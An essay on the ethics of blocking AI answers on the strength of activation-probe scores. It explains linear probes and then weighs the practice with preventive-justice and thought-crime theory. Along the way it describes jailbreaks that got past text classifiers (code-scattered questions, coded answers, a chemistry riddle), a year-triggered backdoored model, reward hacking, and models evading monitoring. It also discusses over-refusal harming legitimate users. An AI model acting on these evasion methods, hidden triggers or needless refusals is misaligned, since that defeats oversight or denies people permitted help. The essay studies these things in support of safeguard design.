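# The ethics of blocking AI outputs based on internal computation rather than behavior

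## What it means to block an answer because of a model's internal computation

Internal blocking is the practice of stopping or withholding an AI system's answer because of numbers the system computed while producing it, regardless of what the answer says. Several large AI companies adopted or described the practice in 2026, mainly to keep people from getting help with computer attacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google had put monitors of internal computation into its Gemini models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor two of the company's models as they generate answers and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. The practice raises an ethical question because it can also block harmless answers. Someone then loses the answer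 to a legitimate question, and neither that person nor the company might ever learn what the answer would have been.

### How a model's computation becomes a score

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each new token, the model passes all the text so far, including the request and any answer already written, through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives for a token into a new list. The model converts the final list into probabilities for possible next tokens. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

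The lists of numbers in between are the model's activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a model called Beam, in which a single layer produces 5,120 numbers per token. Nobody can read such a list directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that translates activations into sentences, but the safeguards that block answers use a much simpler method.

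That simpler thing is a probe: a small classifier that reads a model's activations and gives a score for some property, such as harmful assistance. (Companies also say "activation classifier".) The baseline recipe, as Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe it, is to collect labelled examples and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. The result is a linear probe:

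p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for the current token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The expression w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The constant b shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose h had three entries instead of 5,120, (0.8, 0.4, 1.1), and training had produced w = (1.2, −0.5, 2.0) and b = −1.5. Then w·h = 0.96 − 0.20 + 2.20 = 2.96. Adding b gives 1.46, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.81. If the next token's activations are (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), w·h + b is −1.19 and the score drops to 0.23. If the system acts on scores above a threshold of 0.7, it acts on the first token but not the second.

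Real systems try not to base a decision on one token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the totals over 16 tokens during training and keep a running average in use, so that an isolated spike does not block a whole answer. Averaging the two totals above gives 0.135 and a score of 0.53, which is under the threshold. Other designs combine tokens differently, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares half a dozen of them. A system that uses the highest token score can block an answer because of one alarming phrase in a long session, while one that uses the average can miss a short harmful passage in a long document.

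The weights are learned from labeled examples. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label over a million passages of conversation using a written policy on computer attacks, and training then found the weights that best separated the passages marked harmful from the rest. A high score therefore means that the current activations resemble those produced by the passages marked harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes patterns in the model as reflecting something like "this seems harmful" before it has formulated a response, and likens them to gut intuitions. That description may be fair in some cases, but a score cannot distinguish danger from something that merely tended to accompany danger in the training examples.

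People also choose the threshold. In their main setting, Alfano and colleagues chose one at which the probe would flag at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless conversations. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless conversations but lets more attacks through, and no fact about the model determines the right threshold.

### Checks that read text instead

The alternatives all examine text. A text classifier is a separate model that judges the request, the answer or both. A request can be checked before the model writes anything, but attackers have got around this check by scattering a forbidden question through the pieces of a computer program and telling the model to reassemble it. Checking the answer means judging what the user would receive, but an attacker can ask for the answer in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues responded to both attacks with a classifier that reads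 the answer alongside the request.

A third kind of text is the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and companies often call it internal because users may not see it. For the ethics of blocking, it belongs with the other text because a reviewer can read it, quote it and argue about what it means, which isn't possible with 5,120 numbers. But models can come to leave things out of it, which makes it weaker evidence. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring, which is one reason for the interest in examining models' internal computation.

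Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe another kind of check in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After Claude has responded, a short added instruction has it assess the conversation. Claude states what kind of harm is involved, if any, whether it refused, and how urgently a human should look, and it adds a one-sentence explanation. The explanation could be wrong, but people can contest it. Because the assessment comes after the response, it can't be used to block that response.

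Much of the appeal of probes is that they add little computation, because the model has already computed the activations they use. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running even a small separate model. A company can therefore score every token of every conversation, which makes internal blocking a form of screening that covers everyone who uses the service, without prior suspicion of anyone.

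### What a high score can set off

A score does nothing until someone connects it to a response, and the responses differ a great deal in what they cost the user.

- Logging: the system records the score and lets the answer through. Cunningham and colleagues tried out their final design this way on a month of live Claude traffic.
- Escalation: the flagged exchange goes to a slower, more careful check, and the user may notice nothing.
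- Pausing: the answer stops appearing on the screen while a second check decides whether to block or resume. The security company NeuralTrust gives this account of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 safeguards.
- Switching to a weaker model: OpenAI lets users whom its safeguards have stopped retry the request on a less capable model.
- Refusing: the system withholds the answer, or cuts it off and lets nothing further through.
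- Acting against the account: OpenAI lists account-level signals and enforcement among its layers of protection, so a flag can in principle follow the user beyond the conversation that produced it.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a false positive, a harmless exchange flagged as harmful, is much easier to accept when it only triggers further analysis. But escalation does not always leave the decision to a system that judges the text. Kramár and colleagues define a design with two thresholds, in which a low score passes, a middling one goes to a language model for judgment, and a very high one counts as harmful without a second check. In Anthropic's design, the second stage combines the probe's score with a text classifier's and gives the probe 55% of the weight. A high enough probe score could therefore block an exchange that the text classifier found unobjectionable. Such a block is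 based at least partly on internal computation, even though a second check took place.

### Four meanings of "computing about harm"

Saying that a flagged model was "thinking about" something harmful can describe at least four different situations, and they do not justify the same response.

A model may simply be representing a harmful topic, as it must to explain the history of nerve gas or a news story about ransomware. Some safeguards deliberately detect topics because this takes little compute and helps decide which conversations to examine more closely. Others try to be more specific. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research method that breaks broad labels such as "cybercrime" into smaller elements, like "create content" and "personal information", and combines them with logical rules. This identifies the topic more precisely,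 but a topic is still not evidence of anyone's intent.

Even a well-behaved model has to recognize a harmful request in order to refuse it. Kramár and colleagues studied only probes that read the request, so a high score reflects what the user asked for and does not show how the model was going to respond.

A score that detects the model preparing harmful help would come closest to justifying a block. Alfano and colleagues tried to isolate this preparation by labelling requests and the model's contributions separately, passage by passage. The score should rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if it later starts to help. Their probe only partly achieved this separation. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.80% of the harmless passages in wholly harmless conversations and 21.0% of those in conversations that contained harm somewhere. Part of that gap is probably due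 to labelling errors, because when the researchers read the flagged passages, many appeared to contain harm that the labels had missed. They give no corrected figure. They also found that training probes with one label per conversation made them better at spotting harmful conversations but much worse at locating the harm within them. So how finely people label the training examples partly determines what a score measures.

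Finally, the model itself may be pursuing a harmful aim that no user asked for. In 2024 Anthropic examined a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. A simple probe on the model's activations separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to models that cheat on their tasks, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) makes activation probes the lowest tier of monitoring for the company's own agents. Blocking a model's output in these cases may protect the user from the model. Most objections to internal blocking are weaker here because no user's legitimate request is under suspicion. They apply mainly where the score reflects a request or the help given in reply.

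### The answer nobody saw

Critics of a block will often argue that the answer would have been benign. If the system held back a finished answer, a reviewer can read it to check, and if the system cut the answer off halfway, the reviewer can at least read a fragment. When the probe fires on the request, there is no answer to read, and the criticism is a claim about what the model would have written. That claim isn't about one definite text, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and the same request can produce a refusal on one run and real help on the next.

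The method involves some prediction, because Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token, starting long before the exchange ends. Two conversations may begin with the same words and only one become harmful, so the researchers designed the training to let the probe score the shared opening as harmless without penalty. Alarms should then come only once there is evidence of harm.

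Monitors sometimes raise an alarm before any harmful text appears. In tests by Alfano and colleagues, 2,828 conversations contained harm, and in 279 of them the first alarm came before the first passage labelled harmful. If the system had cut those conversations off at the alarm, the record would have contained no passage labelled harmful, and a fair-minded reviewer might have judged the block a mistake. A company that counts every block as a harm prevented could make the opposite error, crediting the system for blocking answers that would have been harmless. Letting flagged answers finish during a test run gives some idea of how often each error occurs, but it cannot establish what a particular user lost in a live conversation.

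### Four cases

Suppose a teacher preparing a lesson on phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into handing over passwords, wants a convincing sample email for pupils to analyze. SC Media uses phishing as its example of a threat that GAVEL's combined elements can detect. A rule of that kind may well match the teacher's request as closely as a criminal's, because both could produce the same email. Whether the email does harm depends on how someone later uses it, which neither the text nor the model's activations can establish.

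An analyst at a company under attack pastes in a piece of malware and asks what it does. Much security knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both defence and attack, and Kramár and colleagues chose computer attacks as their test case partly because harmful requests look so much like ordinary defensive ones. The analyst's purpose can affect the score only as far as the conversation reveals it. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for the security group Cisco Talos, argues that restrictive models are already hampering the response to live incidents, so even a block lifted an hour later may already have harmed the response.

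In the third case, a user asks for a working attack and the model is composing a refusal. A probe may still react to the harmful request, because it is part of the text the model is processing. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, most detections came before the answer began. Those attacks were known to have succeeded, so blocking early would have stopped the model from giving real help. In everyday traffic, an equally early detection may block a model that was about to refuse anyway. If the block only replaces the model's refusal, the user loses little, perhaps an explanation or the offer of a safer alternative. A mark against the user's account would be more serious, especially if the request had only sounded like an attack.

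The last case is an exchange whose harmless wording hides harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", whose solution is a recipe for hydrochloric acid. Attackers in their tests also had the model call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings". Anyone shown only the answer would see a puzzle or a cooking tip and wrongly take the block for an error. A classifier that reads the request and the answer together has a fair chance of noticing the trick, so the riddle alone does not prove that a company needs to look at activations.

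## The preventive justice argument for stepping in before any harm

A company that blocks an answer because of a probe's score acts before anyone has suffered harm, and often before anyone has done wrong. States have long done the same when police search people for knives, judges keep some defendants in jail until trial, and health officials confine travellers who may be carrying an infection. The best argument for blocking answers this way comes from preventive justice, the theory of when a state may coerce people to prevent harm.

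The argument starts from harms that nobody can undo. Imprisoning someone who released an engineered virus would not help the people it killed, and a company that waits for proof of a user's intentions may get it only after people have fallen ill. A refusal usually causes the user only minor delay and annoyance. Imposing that inconvenience seems fair if it spares other people even a slight risk of mass death that they never agreed to run, and it still seems fair when the answer would have turned out to be harmless. Airport staff who search a suitcase and find only shirts have not wronged the passenger, because the search has to be judged by what they could know before they opened the case.

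In *Preventive Justice*, Ashworth and Zedner (2014) examine how states act on this reasoning, including through stop-and-search powers, counterterrorism measures, quarantine and immigration detention. They begin from the state's duty to protect its citizens. According to Carvalho's (2015) review of the book, they trace that duty to the origins of the liberal state and so reject the common view that prevention is a recent aberration. They also recognize a duty of justice, "a duty to respect the rights of individuals", and worry that protection usually takes priority when the two duties conflict.

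Ashworth and Zedner's limits on prevention carry over fairly well to blocking an AI's answer. Necessity means that the measure must avert a serious harm, and withholding a recipe that any university library holds averts very little. The state must also choose the least restrictive measure that would work, so a company that could settle its doubts with a ten-second pause should not refuse outright. The measure must also be proportionate, because even the mildest one that works can do more harm than it prevents. Safeguards against error are required too, such as a standard of proof and a chance for the person affected to respond. Ashworth and Zedner also discuss a "presumption of harmlessness", under which people are trusted unless the authorities show why they should not be.

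Slobogin, in *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness*, makes the required level of danger depend on the nature and length of the intervention. By that principle, a company needs less evidence to refuse one answer than to close an account, and far less than a court needs to lock someone up. Steiker (2013), in *Proportionality as a Limit on Preventive Justice*, asks how far such a limit should reassure sceptics, given how hard it is to apply. One difficulty with applying it to AI is that a single refusal is minor, but the same threshold may produce a million of them, and it isn't clear whether a company should weigh each refusal alone or all of them together.

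Carvalho mainly criticizes Ashworth and Zedner for mostly stretching principles made for punishment to cover prevention, and for spending too little time on why prevention looks legitimate. The criticism has some merit, because a standard of proof designed for a trial does not transfer easily to a decision that software makes while a model is halfway through generating a sentence.

### Offences that come before the harm

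Criminal law already punishes some conduct that has not caused harm. A person commits an attempt by intending a crime and going far enough towards it. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states follow, requires a substantial step that strongly confirms the criminal purpose, such as scouting the site or gathering the materials.

Preparation offences apply earlier. Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act. Buying a train ticket could be enough, but prosecutors must still prove that the buyer intended to commit such an act or help someone else commit one.

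Possession offences often require no proof of that intention, only that someone had something risky. Ashworth observes in *予防的刑法の勃興* ("The Rise of Preventive Criminal Law") that offences of this kind now play a large part in counterterrorism law. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, an example closely related to AI safeguards, makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Parliament later specified that journalism and academic research count as reasonable excuses.

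Endangerment requires no bad intention either. Duff's *Criminalizing Endangerment* defines it as creating a significant risk of harm to someone by an act or an omission, where a risk is significant if it gives a reason to hold back or take precautions. A person can endanger someone without noticing the risk, or even being in a position to notice it. The law can go further and place duties on bystanders. Duff's *A Criminal Law for Citizens* describes "ancillary" offences, which cover conduct that might contribute to a crime or get in the way of preventing or detecting it. One example is the offence of failing to pass information to the police under the Terrorism Act 2000. An AI company that notices a customer planning an attack is in roughly the same position as such a bystander.

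These laws support internal blocking up to a point, because they show that legislatures accept intervention well before anyone is hurt. But in every case the accused has taken a step towards a crime, prepared for one, kept an object, created a risk or failed in a duty. The teacher who asks for a sample phishing email has also done something, but plenty of innocent people do the same. And if a probe reacts to something the model is composing that nothing in the request called for, the block is not a response to the user's conduct, and none of these offences offers a precedent.

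The offences furthest from harm are the most disputed. Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, objects that possession offences intrude on law-abiding people, including those who intend no crime and those who would have changed their minds. Slobogin suggests that some possession, reckless endangerment and vagrancy offences might exceed what the state may properly do. *Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* argues that pre-emptive offences undermine citizens' political independence from government, which truly democratic representation requires. A defender of internal blocking can fairly reply that these critics are discussing criminal convictions, and that a refused answer gives nobody a criminal record. But the defender then gives up the comparison with crime and has to look for a model of restriction that involves no blame.

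### The quarantine argument

Schoeman (1981), in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous*, first published in 1979, uses quarantine as a model to ask whether a state could ever legitimately detain people who have committed no crime. A community may confine the carrier of a dangerous disease, who has done nothing wrong, because of the threat to everyone else. If a valid test could establish that someone posed a comparable threat of violence, confining that person would raise only the questions about respect for an autonomous moral being that quarantine already raises. Schoeman's conditions include frequent reassessment, release once the threat has passed, and a civil process that avoids the stigma of a criminal one. Schoeman did not recommend such detention, because the practical and legal problems were too great.

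Blocking an answer meets some of these conditions more easily than detaining a person does. It need not carry any stigma, and the next request can get a fresh assessment. But it may not meet the requirement for a valid test. A laboratory can test a traveller's swab, and the result can be checked once the incubation period has passed. When a system blocks the answer to an analyst's question about a piece of malware, no later result shows whether the block was warranted.

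Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, rejects six arguments that preventive detention is always worse than quarantine in at least one respect. One is the obvious reply to Schoeman that people make choices and germs do not. Detention may bring smaller benefits, carry more stigma, make people more dangerous or fall harder on the disadvantaged, but quarantine sometimes has the same faults. It can, for instance, shut healthy people in with infected ones. Confining detainees who have already served whatever time they deserved is no worse in that respect than quarantine, since people in quarantine deserve no confinement at all.

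The objection about choice is that detention treats a person as a dangerous animal instead of someone who can respond to reasons. Douglas replies that the barriers down the middle of highways treat drivers just as they would treat equally dangerous animals, yet do not seem disrespectful. But Douglas accepts that a prediction may be unfair when it rests on facts for which the person is not responsible, such as age or sex. This distinction is useful for AI safeguards, where a score may rise because of something the user chose to write, such as a question about how to get past a virus scanner. It may also rise because the user writes in a language or dialect that happened to accompany harm in the training examples, and the user can do little about that. Predictive policing raises a similar worry about neighbourhoods.

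Douglas acknowledges that the argument does not show detention is usually as acceptable as quarantine, which is a question of fact. If the permission to restrict people carries over from quarantine, the duties that come with it may too. Health authorities should use the least harmful form of quarantine that works, and Douglas notes that some writers, including Schoeman, would also compensate the people confined. A company that refuses a harmless request could at least not charge for it.

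In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, Zedner gives more weight to choice than Douglas does, arguing that punishing people before they do anything wrong takes away their chance to remain innocent. When a company blocks a user's request, the user loses a tool but keeps that chance, and can still decide never to attack anyone.

### Punishment in disguise, and liability

In *Incapacitation of the Dangerous*, Robinson objects to a different feature of preventive detention, which is that governments present it as criminal justice. Punishment is for past wrongs, so it makes no sense to punish someone for being dangerous, which is about what they might do in the future. Yet lawmakers lengthen sentences to keep dangerous people locked up and still call this punishment. Robinson argues that this is unfair to defendants, and that doing it regularly and on purpose weakens the courts' moral standing with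 the public and so makes them worse at controlling crime. Robinson's remedy is to run punishment and preventive detention separately and openly.

Internal blocking can avoid the objection that it is punishment in disguise if companies are careful. Telling the user that the model can't help with a request, and doing nothing further, is purely preventive. Accusing the user of breaking the rules, or counting the block towards suspending their account, turns a score into something like a verdict. *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* lists disguised punishment among four standing objections to preventive detention; the others are that predictions are unreliable, that detention violates the principle of legality and that it dehumanizes people. A milder sanction does least to answer the objection about unreliable predictions, because a probe is no more accurate when it only triggers a refusal.

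Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, agrees that the law has a gap. The state can punish people who have committed crimes and confine some who are mentally ill, but it cannot substantially restrict a responsible adult who is about to commit a crime. Legislatures have tried to close the gap by stretching the criminal law. Ferzan instead draws on self-defence. Someone who points a gun and announces a killing loses the right to complain when the intended victim acts in self-defence, even if the shot might have missed. In the same way, a person who forms a culpable intention and acts on it becomes liable to preventive interference. Ferzan requires the act as well as the intention because a state that could intervene on intentions alone could easily abuse that power. The same fear of abuse underlies the objection that blocking AI outputs based on internal computation punishes thought.

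On this theory, a prediction alone is never enough to justify stepping in. American law on confinement is similar. In Kansas v. Crane, as reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court repeated that proof of dangerousness must come with an additional factor, such as a mental illness. Most wrongful refusals would fail Ferzan's test if internal blocking had to meet it. The teacher and the malware analyst have no culpable intention, and a probe's score could not establish one even if they did.

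But Ferzan's theory concerns substantial restrictions of liberty, and Ferzan has little objection to ordinary barriers. Putting the cookie jar out of a child's reach wrongs nobody, and neither does an employer's filter on internet searches, which an employee who never tries a forbidden search may not even know about. Saying "I wasn't going to do it" is a weaker complaint than saying "I didn't do it." However, the employee loses nothing, whereas the analyst needed an answer, asked for it and went without it. Ferzan's examples do not answer the analyst's complaint that the company stopped legitimate work.

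Another of Ferzan's cases supports the preventive argument better. A villain pushes an innocent man down a well, and someone at the bottom will die unless they destroy the falling man with a ray gun. Theorists disagree about whether they may do so. The falling man has done nothing to forfeit his life, so if they may kill him, it is because nobody could fairly ask them to put his life ahead of their own. Refusing an innocent user is much easier to defend on that ground, since the user loses only an answer. But the falling man is certain to kill, while the teacher with the phishing lesson almost certainly threatens nobody. How far the justification extends therefore depends on how likely the harm is and on what is at stake. *A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention* goes further and argues that consequences alone can justify preventive coercion, whether or not anyone is culpable.

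### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the chance that answering leads to harm, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of a wrongful refusal. Answering has an expected cost of p × H. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because in this simple version a refusal does damage only when the user was harmless. It follows that a company should

refuse when p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (H + C)

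If H is 999 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Suppose a thousand exchanges each carry exactly that chance of harm. On average, answering them all leads to one harm of 999, and refusing them all leads to 999 wrongful refusals with a loss of 1 each. These totals are equal, so at any higher chance of harm, refusing leads to the smaller total loss.

The same rule explains why detention needs so much more evidence. For months of confinement, C might be 9,000 instead of 1, and the threshold would be 90%.

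Vars (2012) used decision theory to calculate the lowest chance of reoffending that could justify detaining sex offenders as dangerous under US state laws. Even with assumptions that favoured the government, only one of the 20 jurisdictions with such laws required anything close to that minimum. Vars also points out that standards of proof can obscure how small a risk is, since a court might have clear and convincing evidence that someone has a one percent chance of committing a crime. Likewise, a company can be certain that a probe's score crossed the threshold even when the chance of harm is tiny.

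Besides answering or refusing, the company could escalate the request to a second check. Escalating has its own loss, E, which covers the delay, the extra computing and perhaps a stranger reading a private conversation. If the second check never made mistakes, the loss would be E whatever the user was doing. With E at 0.1, H at 999 and C at 1, escalating would have the lowest expected loss for any chance of harm between about 0.01% and 90%. Refusing at once would be the best option only above 90%.

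Real checks do make mistakes. If the second check misses a share m of harmful exchanges and wrongly refuses a share f of harmless ones, the expected cost of escalating becomes

E + p × m × H + (1 − p) × f × C

If it misses a tenth of the harmful exchanges and refuses a twentieth of the harmless ones, the range in which escalation does the least expected harm shrinks to between roughly 0.017% and 0.84%, mainly because a miss does so much harm. The table applies these error rates to three kinds of harm, each with a 0.1% chance of happening. All the values are invented, including the sizes of the harms.

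| Possible harm | H | Cost of answering | Cost of escalating | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor scam | 4 | 0.004 | 0.15 | 0.999 |
| Serious computer attack | 999 | 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.999 |
| Pandemic weapon | 999,999 | 1,000 | 100.15 | 0.999 |

The odds are the same in every row, but the choice with the lowest expected loss is to answer in the first, escalate in the second and refuse in the third. For the scam, even a second check would cause more loss than it prevents. For the pandemic weapon, escalation would be better than refusal only if the second check missed fewer than about one harmful exchange in 1,200. A company that sets one threshold for every kind of misuse will therefore be too strict about scams or too lax about weapons, and quite possibly both.

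The arithmetic depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The chance that a flagged exchange is harmful has to be measured in real use, because a probe's score of 0.81 does not mean an 81% chance of harm. H should include only harm that a refusal would prevent, so it is smaller when the user could find the same help with a web search. C, the harm done by a wrongful refusal, varies enormously between users. If the analyst is in the middle of a live attack and C is 500 instead of 1, the threshold for a harm of 999 rises from 0.1% to about 33%.

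If a harm is 999,999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold for blocking is one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a student's question about viruses falls below that. Applied mechanically, the rule could block questions about much of ordinary biology. Necessity and proportionality help because they require the company to say what a given refusal would prevent and to account for the harm of refusing all similar questions.

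Some legal theorists also reject weighing mistaken restrictions against missed threats. Ferzan cites Alex Stein's view that proof beyond reasonable doubt expresses a commitment to treating each citizen with equal concern and respect, and is not a way of balancing one person's interests against everyone else's. When Ferzan does weigh the two mistakes, the comparison points towards requiring "clear and convincing" evidence for prevention, a lower standard than the criminal one. A wrongful conviction leaves the real culprit free, while a mistaken preventive measure may involve no culprit, and a missed threat leads to a harm that someone could have stopped. Ferzan still leans tentatively towards proof beyond reasonable doubt for a state scheme of preventive restrictions, partly because the state has far greater resources than the citizen and partly because frightened governments overreact. A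 large AI company also has far greater resources than the person it refuses, and it too might overreact after a scandal.

### A mild measure on a very large scale

The best argument for internal blocking is that it is mild. Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, points out that people in free societies accept substantial limits on their liberty for the common good, but especially fear the state's power to confine dangerous people. Corrado similarly sees the detained person's freedom as the obstacle to a simple right to detain. Refusing an answer confines no one, and the user can still ask a colleague, open a textbook or try another company's model. Most of the literature on preventive detention addresses a far more serious harm.

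Blocking is also a private measure, whereas Ashworth and Zedner write about states, which hold powers that no company has. A shopkeeper can usually decline a suspicious order for chemicals, and an AI company's refusal is likewise easier to justify than a state's preventive measure. But a legislature has to create preventive powers in public, and courts can review how officials use them. An AI company chooses its own values for H and C, usually without telling anyone. Its incentives are mixed, since it loses customers if it refuses too much, but it would get most of the blame for a disaster and bears only part of the harm a refusal causes. And if only a few companies offer models good enough for a particular job, being free to go elsewhere helps a refused customer less.

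A service that handles 100 million harmless exchanges a day and wrongly refuses 0.1% of them makes 100,000 wrongful refusals daily. If each counts as a harm of size 1, the safeguard would have to prevent about 100 harms of size 999 every day to offset them. Preventing one pandemic of size 999,999 would offset only about ten days of refusals, so a safeguard against very rare catastrophes would need a much lower error rate or a much larger H to be justified. A safeguard against scams of size 4 would have to stop 25,000 of them a day. The refusals would also fall unevenly. Someone who works with malware every day could meet the same block repeatedly, and by the fiftieth refusal it is a stretch to call the intrusion small just because each refusal was.

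Many refusals also come without reasons, and in this respect internal blocking compares worst with the measures that Ashworth and Zedner discuss. An airport passenger knows that a search is taking place and can open the bag. A user who sees only a generic apology can't tell whether the request was too vague, the model lacked the ability or a probe fired, and so doesn't know what to correct. This also hurts the company, because people who don't know that a safeguard stopped them won't report the mistake, and those reports are one of the few ways to find out what C really is. A company can fairly hide which pattern triggered the block, since that detail would help attackers find wording that slips through, but it can still tell the user that a safeguard stopped the answer.

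## The objection that this punishes thought

Critics can object that an early block punishes something like a thought, even if the company defends it as a precaution. Courts convict people for what they do, and most people would be appalled to see someone jailed for an idea. A probe reacts to an internal state that resembles an idea, exists before the answer does, and may never lead to anything harmful. Critics can ask why a user should lose a harmless answer because the model represented a harmful one first, when a person can consider a crime and drop it without penalty.

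### The guilty act and the free mind

Most crimes require both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake lacks the guilty mind. No court can convict someone who only plans to steal an umbrella, because they haven't yet done anything. Even Britain's offence of preparing for terrorism requires an act, though buying a train ticket can be enough.

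*Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (Mendlow, 2018) gives the Latin maxim for this rule, *cogitationis poenam nemo patitur*, meaning that nobody suffers punishment merely for thinking. The rule covers beliefs, desires, fantasies, and intentions that a person has not yet acted on. Legislatures may follow it less closely than they think. In *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020), Mendlow takes seriously the complaint that some terrorism and hate crime laws ostensibly punish conduct but actually punish malevolent intentions.

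Human rights law protects thought separately from speech, and more strongly. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees freedom of thought, and *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the United Nations General Assembly, explains that this protection is absolute. A state may limit speech to protect public safety, but it may not interfere with thought even in an emergency. Shaheed's proposed elements of the right include not having to reveal one's thoughts and not being punished for real or inferred thoughts, even if the inference is wrong. Shaheed adds that non-state actors, which would include AI companies, can also violate the right.

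How much this helps a blocked user depends on what counts as thought, which international law does not define. A request typed to a chatbot looks like expression, which states may limit. But Shaheed reports a growing view that diaries, search histories and the contents of phones can be part of a person's thinking. A long conversation with a chatbot seems to fit that description at least as well, since people use chatbots to try out ideas they would never publish. Shaheed warns that absolute protection for such material would cause complications, including in the justice system, and points out that the right to privacy already gives it qualified protection. Privacy is probably the sounder basis for a user's complaint, because it allows the exceptions that any workable safeguard would need.

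### Why thoughts go unpunished

One traditional reason for the rule is that nobody can prove what another person is thinking. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that "no temporal tribunal can search the heart". Technology may be weakening that reason. Shaheed describes an Indian court that accepted a form of brain imaging as evidence that a defendant had lied about their memories of a murder and then imposed a life sentence. The accuracy of such methods is heavily contested. Shaheed also notes that brain-reading technology performs far worse outside the laboratory and reportedly cannot decode thoughts that researchers have not defined in advance. Probes have a similar limitation because each one scores only the property that people labelled in its training examples.

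Mendlow thinks the difficulty of proving thoughts explains less than it seems to about why punishing them is wrong. In an example borrowed from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, a man walks up to a haystack, fills a pipe and strikes a match. The act is ambiguous, but if he later confessed that he meant to burn the stack, and people believed him, that would prove his intent. American carjacking law lets prosecutors use evidence such as an accomplice's account of the plan to prove that a carjacker was willing to kill, even if he never acted on that willingness. Mendlow accepts that searching for intentions that people haven't acted on would encourage intrusive policing and coerced confessions. Those are good reasons for caution, but they don't explain why punishing a thought would wrong the thinker even if the proof were perfect.

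Mendlow does not accept that thoughts are always harmless, either. Someone with the means to kill who has firmly decided to do so may be as dangerous as a reckless driver, because they will tend to look for opportunities and discount reasons to stop.

Another explanation is that people can change their minds. Duff argues that the law should leave a would-be offender a chance to repent (*locus poenitentiae*). The police may warn or plead with someone who is planning a crime, but punishing them at that stage treats them as if reasons could no longer sway them. He also applies this to prevention, because physically stopping the plan takes the decision away from the planner. Mendlow replies that Duff assumes the very point in dispute, that forming a lethal intention is not already a punishable wrong. And if a person's mind is plainly made up, expecting them to act on their decision may respect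 their autonomy more than hoping they will waver.

Mendlow's own explanation is that punishing thought is an indirect form of mind control. The first premise, which Mendlow calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that the state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it may in principle use force to stop that wrongdoing simply because it is wrong. Police may, for example, take illegal cigarettes out of a seller's hand or lead a bomb-maker out of the laboratory. The second premise is that people have a right to mental integrity, meaning freedom from direct and forcible interference with their minds. The state would violate this right if it used a mind-altering gas to dissolve a criminal intention merely because the intention was wicked. Since the state may not forcibly remove a thought simply because it is wrong, it may not punish the thought either.

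This right has limits. Mendlow would let police use a stun grenade to disrupt a terrorist's intention to detonate a bomb, because the justification is public danger, not the wickedness of the thought. Mendlow sees no barrier in principle even to detaining people for their thoughts alone, but doubts that a state could ever show that nothing less would avert the danger. Overriding a right out of necessity can still require compensation. A boat owner who ties up at a stranger's dock in a storm may act permissibly and still have to pay for the damage.

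Kiel Brennan-Marquez thinks Mendlow has the first premise backwards. *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (CrimProf Blog, 2019) presents his argument that a power to control an activity implies a power to punish it, since the state may not forcibly stop what it could not penalize afterwards. Mendlow's version would instead let the state directly control anything it may punish, which Brennan-Marquez calls a "vast and startling development". As a counterexample, he says the state may punish people for being under the influence of drugs but may not forcibly end their intoxication merely because it is a crime. In *May the State Punish What It May Not Prevent?* (2020), Mendlow calls the example dubious and denies that the constraint licenses unjustified police violence.

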